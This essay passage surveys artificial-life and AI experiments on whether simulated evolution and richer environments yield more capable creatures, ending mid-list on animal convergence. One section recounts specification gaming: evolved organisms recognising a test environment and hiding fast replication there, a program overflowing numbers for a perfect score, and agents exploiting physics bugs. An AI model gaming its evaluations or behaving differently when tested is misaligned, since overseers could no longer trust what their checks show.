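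The year before, Bedau, Snyder and colleagues (1997) had tested two simpler worlds in *A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems*. Evita is like Tierra without parasites. Its programs live on a 40-by-40 grid and compete only by copying themselves quickly. Most of the gains in speed came at the very beginning, and afterwards the population drifted among equally good programs. In the second world, Bugs, creatures jump around small patches of food. At least three major innovations appeared in the first fifth of the run, followed only by drift. Neither world showed a long-term upward trend. Bedau and colleagues did not test Tierra, but expected the same result.

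Geb was the first artificial system to reach class 3. In *Passing the ALife test*, Channon reported 20 runs made in 2001, 17 of which behaved typically. Two nearly went extinct, and in another a mutation left the only species unable to reproduce properly. Channon then criticised the test Geb had passed on two grounds. The shadow drifts away from the real population, so the comparison eventually becomes unfair, and a single gene that survives for ever is enough to make average activity rise without limit. He proposed resetting the shadow to match the real run at regular intervals and using the median gene instead of the average. Geb later passed this stricter version, and in 2019 it was still the only system to have done so.

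De Pinho and Sinapayen have now applied the stricter test to the Tree of Life Simulation. Over 20 runs of two million steps, they judged total activity to be growing without limit in eight, bounded in four and unclear in eight. Once they subtracted the shadow's activity, none of the 20 runs passed, and new adaptive activity was almost always zero. They judged the curves by eye and treated each value of a trait, such as a speed of 3, as a gene. They think the simulation might do better if the components measured were individuals or species.

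The fossil record, by contrast, has no shadow to subtract. Bedau and colleagues argued that a family has to be well adapted to leave fossils at all. That is plausible, but without the subtraction, Earth's test was easier than the one the Tree of Life Simulation failed. Also, the number of known families rises towards the present partly because recent rocks are better preserved.

Passing doesn't require intelligence either. Standish, in *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics*, found class 3 behaviour in a simple mathematical model of an ecology at intermediate mutation rates. A simulated world that kept producing new kinds of beetle forever would pass, even if the beetles never became more intelligent.

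### Four explanations, and how to tell them apart

If *too little computation* is the problem, a larger population or a longer run should raise the level at which progress stops, with no change to the rules. Bedau and colleagues were confident, based partly on their unpublished experience with the models, that this would not help Evita or Bugs. That is easy to believe for Evita, where programs can improve only by copying faster and there is presumably a fastest possible program.

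In *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb*, Channon varied the length of the simulated world from 10 to 80 cells and the limit on neurons from 20 to 160. He measured an organism's complexity as the number of different genes that help build its brain. Raising either limit alone soon stopped increasing the complexity of the most complex organism. Raising both together kept increasing it as far as he could test, with runs that took years. *Practical Steps Toward Indefinite Scalability* (2020) cites this work as evidence that a lack of computing power is at least part of what limits artificial life.

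The growth is only logarithmic, though, so each doubling of both limits adds the same small amount. Suppose it adds three genes. The sides of Channon's largest square world would have to double about 29 times for it to hold 10^21 organisms, as many as Earth has nematodes, and the limit on brains would rise in step to some 60 billion neurons. The most complex organism would gain fewer than 90 genes. A real nematode has about 20,000, though many of them have nothing to do with its nervous system. Channon concludes that results comparable to nature's will almost certainly need complexity to grow faster with scale than it does in Geb.

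*Too simple a world* is clearly the limit in Bugs. Food there comes in blocks of three by three sites. A strategy is a cycle of jumps, and bugs that share a cycle can live on the same block without colliding, one to each site. Nine sites allow a cycle of nine at most, so a bug that has found one has nothing left to gain from a longer cycle, however long the run. To test this explanation in general, one changes the world and leaves the computation and the encoding alone. If the world was the limit, a stalled population should start improving again and then stall at a higher level. (Controlled experiments of this kind exist for more capable creatures than bugs.)

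Making the blocks larger would soon expose a different limit. A bug senses only whether there is food on its own site and the four next to it, and its genome assigns one jump to each pattern it can sense. On a block of ten by ten, all 64 interior sites look the same, so a bug has to make the same jump from each. Most of the possible routes therefore can't be encoded in any genome. The cause is *an encoding that cannot express more*, which neither extra food nor extra time would fix. The Tree of Life Simulation has a similar restriction, since its agents can change their speed or add a sensor but can't evolve a new kind of organ.

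Encodings can also fail less visibly. Tierra's instructions can in principle express any program, but a useful one may be so many mutations away that no population would reach it. A designer could find out which limit applies by writing a better creature by hand and adding it to a stalled population, much as Agüera y Arcas and colleagues added hand-written replicators to their soups of random code. There are three possible results:

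- If no genome describes the better creature, the encoding is the limit.
- If a genome exists but the creature fails to spread, the world doesn't reward the improvement.
- If the creature takes over, the world and the encoding both had room for it, and the search had failed to find it. More computation might have helped, or an encoding that put the creature fewer mutations away.

The last explanation is *a missing ingredient*. Bedau and colleagues think that living things create new niches for one another, which make still more niches possible. A tree, for example, is food, shelter and a surface to climb. Evita and Bugs have nothing of this sort. Echo's agents do fight and trade, but Echo stalled too, so interaction alone doesn't seem to be enough. Channon suggests that the missing ingredient is a series of major transitions, such as single cells joining into bodies, after which selection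 can act on the larger unit. Channon et al. (2024), in *Editorial Introduction*, also point to the evolution of evolvability, meaning changes that make later useful changes more likely.

The idea that simulated evolutions stall because an ingredient is missing is hard to refute until someone names the ingredient, because another can always be proposed. A named ingredient can be tested by running the same world with and without it at several scales. Adding a missing ingredient should change how fast complexity grows with scale. If it only raises complexity by the same amount in every run, the population will stall again at a slightly higher level. Experiments have produced simple digital versions of some evolutionary transitions, including cells that reproduce as a group, but so far none has led to a long series of further transitions.

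### Why doesn't software evolve?

In *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, Yampolskiy (2018) looked at the simulated evolution of computer programs rather than creatures. He found no case in which it had produced a non-trivial program from scratch without human help, counting a program as non-trivial if an experienced programmer would need at least an hour to write it. Language models now write a good deal of software, but they learn from programs that people wrote, so this doesn't contradict his finding.

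One of Yampolskiy's examples is a system whose makers said it created software autonomously. It needed 5,700 generations to evolve a program that printed "hi" followed by some random characters, and 6,057,200 to evolve one that printed "I love all humans". Yampolskiy compares this to guessing strings by brute force, which is a little unfair. The second text is 15 characters longer, so blind guessing with 27 symbols would have taken about 10^21 times as many attempts. The system needed only about 1,000 times as many generations, so selection did help. But the target text was fixed in advance, and few useful programs have a target that can be scored letter by letter.

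Yampolskiy considers six explanations for why simulated evolutions stopped. He thinks it very unlikely that thousands of researchers have all programmed evolution wrongly. If the algorithms don't represent Darwin's theory, he says, the critics should supply ones that do. He rejects the idea that the environments are too simple, because he considers the internet and virtual worlds such as Second Life more complex than the early Earth. The other three explanations are that computers are too weak, that software by its nature can't evolve, and that the theory of evolution is incomplete. He settles on weak computers, partly because neural networks also disappointed people for decades until there was enough computing power.

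His case against the environment explanation is weak. A virtual world can be full of detail for human visitors and still offer an evolving program almost nothing it can sense, eat or use. He also first blames computing power, then says that software doesn't evolve because the space of working programs is huge and broken up, so that small changes rarely lead to small improvements, which is a claim about the encoding. The two explanations are compatible if a broken-up space merely makes the search longer, but then a better encoding might save far more computation than a faster computer could supply.

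To show how much computation nature had, Yampolskiy quotes an estimate that starts from 10^31 cells, each with 10^6 letters of DNA and dividing about every 10^6 seconds. Over three billion years that comes to

10^31 cells × 10^6 letters × 10^11 divisions = 10^48 letters copied

Reading genes and building proteins brings the total to about 10^50 operations. The same estimate gives all the world's computers a combined speed of 10^20 operations per second, so they would take about 3 × 10^22 years. But this is the wrong quantity for a designer to match, because most of that copying happened in bacteria, and copying genomes takes almost no computation, as in the pellet example.

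### How small the runs were

A better comparison is the number of creatures multiplied by the time they lived. The table counts each time step as one second, which is generous because a creature can usually take only one action per step. The sizes of Evita and Geb come from published figures. The entry for Sims's creatures is based on assumed values of 300 creatures, 100 generations and 10-second tests, and the entry for the Tree of Life Simulation is based on an assumed average of one agent per cell.

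| System | Creatures alive | Length of one run | Creature-seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sims's creatures | 300 | 1,000 seconds | 3 × 10^5 |
| Evita | up to 1,600 | 250,000 steps | 4 × 10^8 |
| Geb, 2001 | up to 400 | 6 million steps | 2 × 10^9 |
| Tree of Life Simulation | 2,500 | 2 million steps | 5 × 10^9 |
| Geb, largest world, 2019 | up to 6,400 | 3 million steps | 2 × 10^10 |
| Earth's nematodes | 10^21 | 10^16 seconds | 10^37 |

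Over their history, Earth's nematodes have lived through 5 × 10^26 times as many creature-seconds as the largest Geb run contained. The nematodes alive today match that run's total in about 20 trillionths of a second.

Measuring in seconds overstates the gap somewhat, because simulated lives are short. The 2001 run of Geb had more than 580 million births, so an organism lasted about four steps on average. If a nematode lives for about 10^6 seconds, or 12 days, then Earth has had 10^31 nematode births, 2 × 10^22 times as many as Geb. The gap in generations is far smaller. Geb had roughly 1.5 million generations, and Yampolskiy quotes an estimate of 10^12 since life began, about 700,000 times as many. So Earth's advantage comes much more from the number of creatures alive at once than from the number of generations.

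Suppose a useful innovation appears in one birth in 10^15. The chance of it appearing in that Geb run would be less than one in a million, but among Earth's nematodes it would have appeared 10^16 times. A researcher watching Geb would see no further progress and couldn't tell whether the next step was impossible or merely rare.

This defence doesn't work for every system. Bugs would stay at cycles of nine however long it ran, because nothing better exists in that world. And if Geb's logarithmic growth continued, a far larger run would improve it only slightly. But because these runs were small, we can't safely infer from their standstills that a vastly larger run in a different world would stop too. Bedau and colleagues noticed that the rising curve for Earth's fossils resembles the first part of the curve for Bugs, before progress stopped. Their preferred explanation for the fossil curve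 was that life keeps making new niches, but they allowed that Earth's biosphere may not have reached its standstill yet.

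## Does a richer or more accurate world produce more capable creatures?

Several experiments have compared the same kind of creature in plainer and richer worlds, and the richer world has usually produced more capable creatures. But "richer" can mean that the physics is closer to reality, that the creatures face a greater variety of tasks, or that they share the world with others that keep adapting. The experiments give good evidence that variety helps and some evidence that adapting rivals do. They give no evidence that more accurate physics helps, because the richer worlds ran on the same physics as the plainer ones. The distinction matters because a finer physical simulation can multiply the computation by many orders of magnitude, while an extra puzzle or obstacle may add very little.

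### Rewarding the easy steps

The clearest result comes from Avida, the platform for self-copying programs. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues started each population with 3,600 copies of a program 50 instructions long. Fifteen instructions copied the program, and the other 35 did nothing. Copying errors changed, added or deleted instructions.

A program could get extra processing time, and so reproduce faster, by reading in strings of 32 bits and writing out the correct result of a logic function. The hardest of the nine functions, EQU, compares two strings and gives a 1 wherever they match and a 0 wherever they differ. Avida's language has only one built-in logical operation, NAND, which gives a 0 when both inputs are 1 and a 1 otherwise. EQU takes at least five NANDs, plus instructions that move the strings around, and the shortest program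 the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions. Performing EQU made a program run 32 times faster, while performing one of the easiest functions doubled its speed.

Lenski and colleagues then changed which functions earned a reward and kept everything else the same.

| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the simpler functions | 360 | 124 (34%) |
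| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations in the last row failed even though they tried more programs, about 21 million different ones each, compared with 12 million in the populations that could earn every reward. The simpler rewards clearly made a large difference, but the experiment doesn't prove that EQU can't evolve without them, because fifty failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6 per cent.

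Avida keeps a complete record of ancestry, which shows why. In one population that Lenski and colleagues studied, the first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and EQU depended on 35 of them. Of those 35, one was new, eight came from the original ancestor, and the other 26 had appeared earlier in the lineage. Twenty-two of the 35 also served simpler functions. The second-to-last mutation on the way to EQU had destroyed one of the simplest functions and cut the program's fitness by more than half, but EQU disappeared when the researchers reversed it.

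No single simpler function was essential. Lenski and colleagues tried all 36 ways of removing the rewards for one or two of them, and EQU evolved at least once under each. The success rate was somewhat lower, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.08). This suggests that a designer's list of intermediate rewards doesn't have to be exactly right. However, these populations could still earn rewards for at least six simpler functions, and apart from removing all the rewards, the experiment didn't test rewarding fewer than six.

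Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to object that they had biased the experiment by choosing a function that builds on simpler, useful ones. They replied that evolutionary theory requires exactly this. That is a fair answer about biology, but it is less reassuring for someone trying to evolve intelligence, because nobody has a ranking of the abilities that lead to general intelligence like the easy ranking of logic functions by the number of NANDs they need.

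Avida's world also has almost no physics, only bit strings, processing time and neighbouring cells that programs can copy themselves into. The difference between 23 successes and none therefore came entirely from the variety of rewarded tasks.

### Obstacle courses that train for other courses

A designer who can't list the intermediate steps could let a program invent them. Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, tried this with a simulated two-legged walker that has to cross stumps, gaps, stairs and rough ground. The walker's body is fixed, and a small neural network controls it. The program trains the network with a method called evolution strategies. At each step it makes 512 slightly altered versions, tests them all and shifts the network towards the ones that did best.

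POET starts with a single flat course and mutates the courses as well as training the walkers. It keeps a new course only if it is neither too hard nor too easy for the current walkers, and it gives priority to courses that differ from earlier ones. Up to 20 courses are active at once, each with its own walker. At regular intervals, POET tests the walkers on one another's courses, and a walker that does better on another course replaces that course's current walker.

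Wang and colleagues took five difficult courses that POET had created and solved, and trained new walkers directly on each one. A walker needed 230 points to pass. The best of five attempts on each course scored between 13.6 and 39.6. Walkers lost 100 points for falling over, so they learned to stand still in front of a dangerous obstacle until time ran out.

The researchers then tried a planned series of lessons, starting on flat ground and increasing the difficulty in small steps towards a target course. This often worked for the easiest of three difficulty levels, but not for the two harder ones. They also ran POET without transfers between courses, and it solved none at the hardest level.

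In one run, a walker got better at crossing flat ground by training on a course that seemed irrelevant to it. The walker had first learned to shuffle along the flat course without standing up properly. POET copied it to a new course with small stumps, where crouching made it trip, and over several hundred rounds of training it learned to stand and jump. POET then moved this upright walker back to the flat course. After further training there, it scored 349, while the original shuffling walker reached only 309 with the same amount of training.

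The comparison favours POET in some ways. The target courses were ones it had already solved, and there may be equally hard courses that it would never solve. Wang and colleagues accept that POET can't guarantee reaching a particular target, which is a serious limitation if the target is intelligence. They gave the planned lessons as many training steps as POET had used on the line of courses leading to each target. That total leaves out the steps POET used on courses that turned out to contribute nothing, and a designer would need computing time for those too.

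POET's world also limits how difficult its courses can get, because the program caps the height of stumps and the width of gaps, and a walker with fixed legs can only jump so far. The follow-up paper, *Enhanced POET* (2020), says the restricted world and the lack of a general measure of progress made it hard to judge the method's potential. Every course used the same simple two-dimensional physics, so POET, like Avida, is evidence that variety helps, rather than more accurate physics.

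### Bodies that make learning easier

*Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution* (Gupta, Savarese and colleagues, 2021) compared worlds more directly. Its creatures had a round head and jointed limbs, and their bodies evolved. Offspring inherited a mutated version of the parent's body but nothing the parent had learned, so each creature's neural network learned to control its body from scratch through reinforcement learning.

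Gupta and colleagues evolved some populations on flat ground, some on randomly generated hills, steps and rubble, and some on the same varied ground with the added task of pushing a box to a target. Each run trained about 4,000 bodies over an average of ten generations. They then picked the ten best bodies from each world, gave them fresh networks and trained them on eight new tasks, including patrolling, escaping, climbing a slope and moving a ball.

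On seven of the eight tasks, bodies that evolved in the box-pushing world did better than bodies that evolved on flat ground. Bodies that evolved on varied ground without a box did better than the flat-ground bodies on five of the six tasks that tested agility and stability, but about the same at handling objects. These advantages grew when Gupta and colleagues cut the training time to a fifth.

Rough ground gave creatures better bodies for moving about but didn't help them push things, which suggests that variety doesn't improve every ability. Some of the new tasks also resembled the richer worlds quite closely. One involved obstacles and another involved pushing a box on a slope, and the flat-ground populations had faced neither.

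Gupta and colleagues use the term "morphological intelligence" for how much a body helps its owner learn. They attribute the improvement to bodies that were more stable and used less energy, which makes many kinds of movement easier to control. This is useful to an animal, but it is far from reasoning. The learning method was the same in every world and didn't evolve, so the experiment can't show whether a richer world would also produce better brains. There were only three evolutionary runs per world, and some of the ten best bodies may have been close relatives, so the 50 test results for each task and world are weaker evidence than they might seem.

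*More complex environments may be required to discover benefits of lifetime learning* (2024) suggests that a world can be too simple for evolving robots to show any gain from learning. If the same is true of simulated animals, selection in a simple world could remove the ability to learn, because learning takes time and a fixed reflex would work just as well.

### Rivals that raise the difficulty

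Creatures can set tasks for each other, without a designer, because an improvement in one creates a problem for the rest. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI studied this using a simulated game of hide-and-seek (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019). Teams of one to three players competed in a space with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. At each moment, the hiders gained a point if all of them were out of sight and lost one if not, and the seekers scored the opposite. Players got no reward for touching a box or a ramp. They had no genes and learned by reinforcement learning against opponents that were improving at the same time.

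| Games played | New behaviour |
|---|---|
| From the start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them in place |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to get over the walls of the shelters |
| About 110 million | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there |
| About 380 million | Seekers climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
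| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

Each new behaviour was a response to the one before. Baker and colleagues had expected the series to end with the locked ramps. Variety also contributed. The program changed the rooms, the number of players and the number of boxes from game to game, and fewer stages appeared when the researchers reduced this randomness. The boxes and ramps mattered too, because players need objects to barricade a door.

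The amount of computation also mattered. When each round of learning used a quarter of the standard amount of experience or less, the agents never learned to lock the ramps. Someone who had tried only those settings might easily have concluded that the world was too simple.

The researchers also tested whether what the players had learned over six rounds of strategy and counter-strategy was useful outside the game. They retrained them on separate tasks that tested abilities such as navigation, construction and keeping track of hidden objects. On several of these, the hide-and-seek players learned faster or scored higher than untrained networks, and also did better than networks that had trained by seeking out novelty. But Baker and colleagues described the differences as "not drastic", and thought the skills were too closely tied to hide-and-seek to adapt easily.

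This evidence that rivals help is weaker than Avida's evidence that graded tasks do. Rivals clearly drove the changes in strategy, but the transfer test compared whole training methods rather than the same world with and without opponents. Geb's organisms also have rivals, yet their complexity grows only logarithmically with scale, so rivals alone don't guarantee rapid progress.

### Millions of tasks, and worlds on demand

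DeepMind tested variety on a larger scale with XLand (2021), a three-dimensional world in which a program generates both the terrain and the rules of the games. Its agents trained on about 700,000 games, some with other players, in 4,000 worlds. DeepMind then tested them on games it had kept out of training. The agents scored in nearly all the generated test games where scoring was possible, and they could also take part in hand-written games such as hide-and-seek and capture the flag.

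AdA (2023), a later DeepMind agent, trained in an expanded version of XLand and learned to work out an unfamiliar game over several attempts, about as quickly as people did. When the researchers varied the number of training tasks, agents with a larger pool adapted better to new ones. This comparison is more useful to a designer than XLand's overall success because it isolates the effect of variety. However, the generator that produced all of the training tasks also produced most of the test tasks, so the agents mainly showed that they could handle new combinations of familiar elements.

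Both projects are several years old, and newer systems can generate the whole scene. Genie 3, which DeepMind announced in August 2025, turns a written description into a world that a person or an AI agent can move through. Later that year DeepMind reported that SIMA 2, an agent that follows instructions in video games, could also act sensibly in newly generated Genie 3 worlds. This is evidence that the agent copes with unfamiliar surroundings, but it doesn't show that generated worlds produce more capable agents than ordinary games do.

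Generated worlds would give an evolutionary simulation variety with little human effort, but the limits that DeepMind listed for Genie 3 would be a problem for this use. A world stayed consistent for only a few minutes, agents could take a limited range of actions, and the system had trouble modelling several independent agents in the same place. Evolution needs worlds that last for many lifetimes and contain large populations. A large neural network also has to produce every frame, which would take a lot of computation even for simple creatures in simple surroundings.

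### What simulator errors show about accuracy

The box-riding seekers exploited a flaw in the simulated physics. Players could move themselves even when they weren't touching the ground, so a seeker standing on a box could grip it and move both itself and the box across the floor, which a real person couldn't do.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects many stories of this kind from researchers in artificial evolution. In one, a program was supposed to evolve a gentle way to brake aircraft as they landed on a ship. It evolved an enormous braking force instead, which overflowed the computer's number format, registered as zero and earned a perfect score. In another, Charles Ofria, one of the Avida researchers, wanted to stop his digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and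 removed those that had sped up. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop copying themselves there, but kept reproducing quickly elsewhere.

Only the first of these is an error in simulated physics. Ofria's organisms exploited his selection method, and perfect physics would not have prevented this. The collection can't show how often such things happen, because researchers remember and retell the surprising cases. But together with Sims's warning about bugs in the physics, it is good evidence that evolution will exploit any loophole that is easier to reach than the intended skill.

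A more accurate world would not necessarily produce more intelligent creatures. The harm a loophole does depends on what it replaces. The aircraft program had nothing left to learn once it had a perfect score, and a creature that could draw energy from nothing would have little reason to look for food. In hide-and-seek, however, the unrealistic physics gave the seekers a way past the locked ramps, and the hiders then had to learn another defence, so the flaw added two stages to the contest.

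A designer therefore needs to close the loopholes that let creatures succeed without skill, which may take much less than copying nature. Conserving energy exactly would remove many of these loopholes, even if the rest of the physics were crude. Creatures that must eventually work as robots need more accurate physics, because a gait that relies on a simulator's mistake will fail on a real floor.

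Simulated brains could control real robots, which would provide accurate physics without the need to simulate it. Shulman and Bostrom considered this and rejected it. Real bodies move in real time, so repeating important evolutionary developments might take millions of years, and somebody would first have to build robots that could survive and reproduce in the wild.

Accuracy might still matter indirectly, by letting creatures do more things, such as splitting or sharpening a stick. A designer could add such actions one by one as special rules, but would have to think of them all. To find out whether physical detail helps in this way, researchers would have to run the same creatures with the same tasks and rivals under cruder and finer physics, then test them all in another world.

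### Is the world the bottleneck?

Shulman and Bostrom favoured an artificial world over a natural one. They pointed out that nature may not select for intelligence even when thinking brings rewards, because a better brain may use more energy or take longer to mature. In a very dangerous place, an animal may also die before it can benefit from learning. A designer could make the world safer and set tests that gradually get harder.

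Ngo (2020), in *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*, was less sure that people would know how to build such a world. He contrasted the *easy paths hypothesis*, that many environments would lead a capable learning system to general intelligence, with the *hard paths hypothesis*, that such environments are rare and most would leave it with only narrow skills. He also distinguished how much better a generally intelligent system would perform in an environment from how easily a system could reach general intelligence there through small improvements. An environment could reward intelligence richly and still offer no path to it. Avida, for example, offered its largest reward for EQU, but some populations never evolved it.

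Ngo's main evidence was the history of AI. Researchers had expected that playing chess well would require general intelligence, but then they built machines that played superbly and could do nothing else. The same happened with Go and StarCraft. Training rewards a system for its performance on the tasks it is trained on, and nobody has a principled way to reward it for being good at very different tasks it hasn't met.

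He also proposed a thought experiment in which an animal species has as many neurons as humans do, with no added weight or energy use. Its body stays the same, and its brain evolves for a hundred million years. Ngo expected nearly every species to gain some narrow mental skills, but most never to do advanced mathematics or discover scientific laws. Many animals are too solitary for communication to matter much, and others have no limbs suited to complex tools. He listed features that may have helped our own ancestors, including large groups, cooked meat, long childhoods, teaching and dexterous fingers. If intelligence needed many of these at once, the designer of a simulation could easily leave one out. Ngo thought flexible interaction with objects would be especially hard to simulate, and said even the best video games were far from achieving it.

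The experiments offer some evidence on this disagreement but don't settle it. Avida shows that an entirely artificial world can work well when it rewards the right intermediate steps, as Shulman and Bostrom would expect. POET's results fit their view less well. Planned lessons, a small-scale version of the smooth series of tests they recommend, failed on its harder courses. A branching set of courses succeeded, partly because walkers picked up useful skills in places that no one had planned.

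None of these experiments measured general intelligence. Avida's result concerns one logic function, POET's concerns walking, and Gupta and colleagues' study compared how well different bodies helped a network learn to move. Even XLand and AdA tested agents only on games in a particular kind of simulated space. A world that improves these abilities won't necessarily produce general intelligence, just as better chess programs didn't lead to machines that could hold a conversation.

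A commenter on Ngo's essay doubted that environments were the bottleneck, since nobody had failed to solve Go for lack of a good simulator, and AI systems still played plenty of existing games badly. Ngo conceded that the claim was weaker for the AI of the time, and said he was mainly thinking about later decades. He asked whether researchers who suddenly had 10,000 times as much computation, and algorithms ten years ahead, would know what to apply them to. More recently, Redwood Research's *Trust me bro just one more RL scale* mostly dismisses the argument that better reinforcement learning environments will push AI progress above its existing trend, which it describes as fast. This is a forecast about current AI systems, and the trend may already include steady improvements in their environments.

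Ngo also accepted that GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, was evidence that the environment mattered less than he had thought. It had learned a wide range of abilities by predicting text. Another commenter said this might be easier than evolving the same abilities, because speaking and understanding language are useful only together, so neither is likely to evolve first. A model trained on human writing learns from a language that already exists, but creatures descended from simulated worms would have to overcome that obstacle themselves unless the designer put speakers in their world.

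## Was Earth lucky, and would another world do as well?

The formula for the computation needed to simulate evolution includes the number of runs, which estimates so far have set to one. That is reasonable only if a world like Earth usually produces intelligence. The path to humans may have depended on rare mutations and accidents, or Earth may have been unusually suitable. Laboratory experiments on bacteria and the existence of clever animals outside our own lineage provide some evidence, but it is hard to interpret because we could only have found ourselves on a planet where intelligence evolved.

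### Replaying evolution in a flask

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined replaying the tape of life. He expected any replay to follow a radically different path, because each event depends on everything before it. Biologists call this dependence *historical contingency*. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* describes one way it can arise. Some mutations help only an organism that already carries certain others, so the order of mutations matters, and an early accident can determine which later improvements are possible.

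Nobody can replay Earth's history, but researchers can replay the evolution of bacteria in a flask. In 1988 Richard Lenski, who later worked on the Avida study of logic functions, founded twelve populations from identical *E. coli*. They have lived ever since in a liquid with limited glucose. The liquid also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen is present. Lenski's team regularly freezes samples, which it can later revive and let evolve again.

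In most respects the twelve populations have evolved alike. Their cells became plumper, and National Geographic's *A New Step In Evolution* reports that parallel changes like this often involve the same genes. *Parallel but distinct adaptive routes in the budding and fission yeasts* reports that half the populations evolved higher mutation rates. It also finds that fitness gains follow a similar curve across populations, even though the exact mutations differ. The main exception is that one population evolved the ability to eat citrate after 15 years. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, report that none of the other eleven had done so after 30 years.

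That population might have had an extremely rare mutation, or its earlier history might have prepared it for a more ordinary one. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, tested this by replaying its evolution. They revived bacteria from 12 points in its first 33,000 generations, let them evolve for thousands more, and tested 40 trillion cells. Only a handful of citrate eaters appeared, none of them from the original ancestor, and later bacteria were more likely to produce them. An earlier mutation had evidently made the ability to eat citrate more likely to evolve, though it was still rare.

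National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations* puts the odds of the innovation in the original experiment at one in ten trillion per bacterium per generation. At those odds, the 2001 run of Geb, the simulated world of fighting and mating creatures, would have had about a 1 in 17,000 chance of producing it in 580 million births.

However, these odds apply to one set of conditions. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, question what the long wait shows about contingency. In an earlier experiment, they and their colleagues gave *E. coli* citrate and almost nothing else to eat. Citrate eaters appeared repeatedly, sometimes within about a dozen generations. So the innovation may be fairly predictable without glucose, even if it depends on history when glucose is also supplied.

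The kind of contingency involved matters to a designer. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* points out that people use "contingency" both for an unlikely event and for one that is likely once something else has happened. If a useful mutation is merely unlikely, it will appear sooner in a larger population. If it depends on an earlier mutation, the world has to preserve the earlier one until then, or the designer has to add it by hand. If the citrate result is typical, changing what the world rewards can be far more effective than waiting. But evolving the ability to eat a new food is a small step compared with evolving a brain, so the experiment can't show how repeatable the larger steps were.

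### Clever animals on separate branches

Animals that became intelligent separately provide evidence about whether brains evolved by luck. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom describe it as a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. They say it was also an ancestor of earthworms and nematodes. Octopuses have more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles do. They remember, use tools and communicate by changing their appearance.

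Crows and humans last shared an ancestor about 300 million years ago. Without any training, a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, which split from our lineage about 100 million years ago, use tools, have some sense of number and can recognise themselves in a mirror. If memory, learning and tool use had needed extraordinary luck to evolve after the first nervous systems, we wouldn't expect to find them in so many lineages.

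Birds are an especially useful case because their brains look so different from ours. Mammals have a *neocortex*, an outer sheet with six layers of neurons, whereas birds have clusters of neurons. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) recounts a long dispute about how the two are related. In the 1960s, the neuroanatomist Harvey Karten found that circuits in one of these clusters resembled circuits in the neocortex, and concluded that birds and mammals had inherited them from a common ancestor. Luis Puelles later compared embryos, found that the structures grow from different regions, and concluded that they had evolved independently.

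Three studies published in *Science* in February 2025 combined these approaches. Fernando García-Moreno and colleagues tracked developing neurons in chickens, mice and geckos. The finished circuits were very similar, but they formed at different times, in different orders and in different parts of the brain. In *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, Bastienne Zaremba and colleagues reported that similar circuits were made of different kinds of neuron. Birds share most types of inhibitory neuron, which quieten other neurons, with mammals and reptiles, but many of the excitatory types, which pass signals on, have diverged. In the third study, Niklas Kempynck and Nikolai Hecker compared mice, chickens and people, and found that some of the same DNA sequences help to shape these brain regions in all three.

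The studies make it likely that complex circuits evolved at least twice among vertebrates, but they haven't ended the dispute. Quanta Magazine reported that experts still disagreed about whether the results favoured Karten or Puelles. *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* describes a continuing debate about which forebrain regions correspond across vertebrates. The separate lineages also share an ancestor that already had a vertebrate brain, with many of the same parts. Their evolution is therefore better evidence about how a lizard-like brain could become a crow's than about how a worm's could become a lizard's.

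If the circuits did evolve separately, a simulated world doesn't have to lead its creatures to a six-layered cortex. What the two groups have in common may be a better guide to what their brains need. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* lists four features that seem to have evolved independently in birds and mammals:

- many neurons in regions that combine information
- an area that does the work of the prefrontal cortex, which mammals use for planning
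- a dense supply of the signalling chemical dopamine to those regions
- patterns of activity that can hold something in working memory

An encoding for simulated brains should at least be able to express an equivalent of each of these. But the list comes from comparing only two groups with a common ancestor, so other kinds of brain might not need some of them.

### What a shared ancestor can hide

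Shulman and Bostrom accept convergence as evidence, with several caveats. Octopuses, crows, elephants and people all have neurons because their common ancestor had them, and as far as anyone can tell from those lineages, neurons evolved only once. If that took extraordinary luck, every intelligent animal on Earth has benefited from it. Eyes evolved in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same regulatory genes, which the common ancestor already had. Another lucky but less obvious feature of that ancestor might likewise have made large brains possible later.

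The animals also share a planet. Some people suspect that the asteroid that killed off the large dinosaurs allowed both clever birds and clever mammals to evolve. If so, crows and elephants owe their intelligence partly to the same accident. Shulman and Bostrom think luck with asteroids or geology is unlikely to matter much to AI designers. They are less sure about neurons, because a simple model of a neuron might omit something subtle that evolution found by luck.

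Crows and elephants are clever, but only humans have reached human-level intelligence, so there might be a very difficult step between the two. These animals' way of thinking might also be as hard to develop into general intelligence as a chess program's. On the other hand, we might be the only species at that level because we arrived first. Humans have taken over the role of dominant tool user and driven other animals to extinction, so a planet where intelligence evolves easily could still have only one such species at a time.

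In his slides, Shulman draws three possible conclusions from the clever animals, and each implies something different for a designer:

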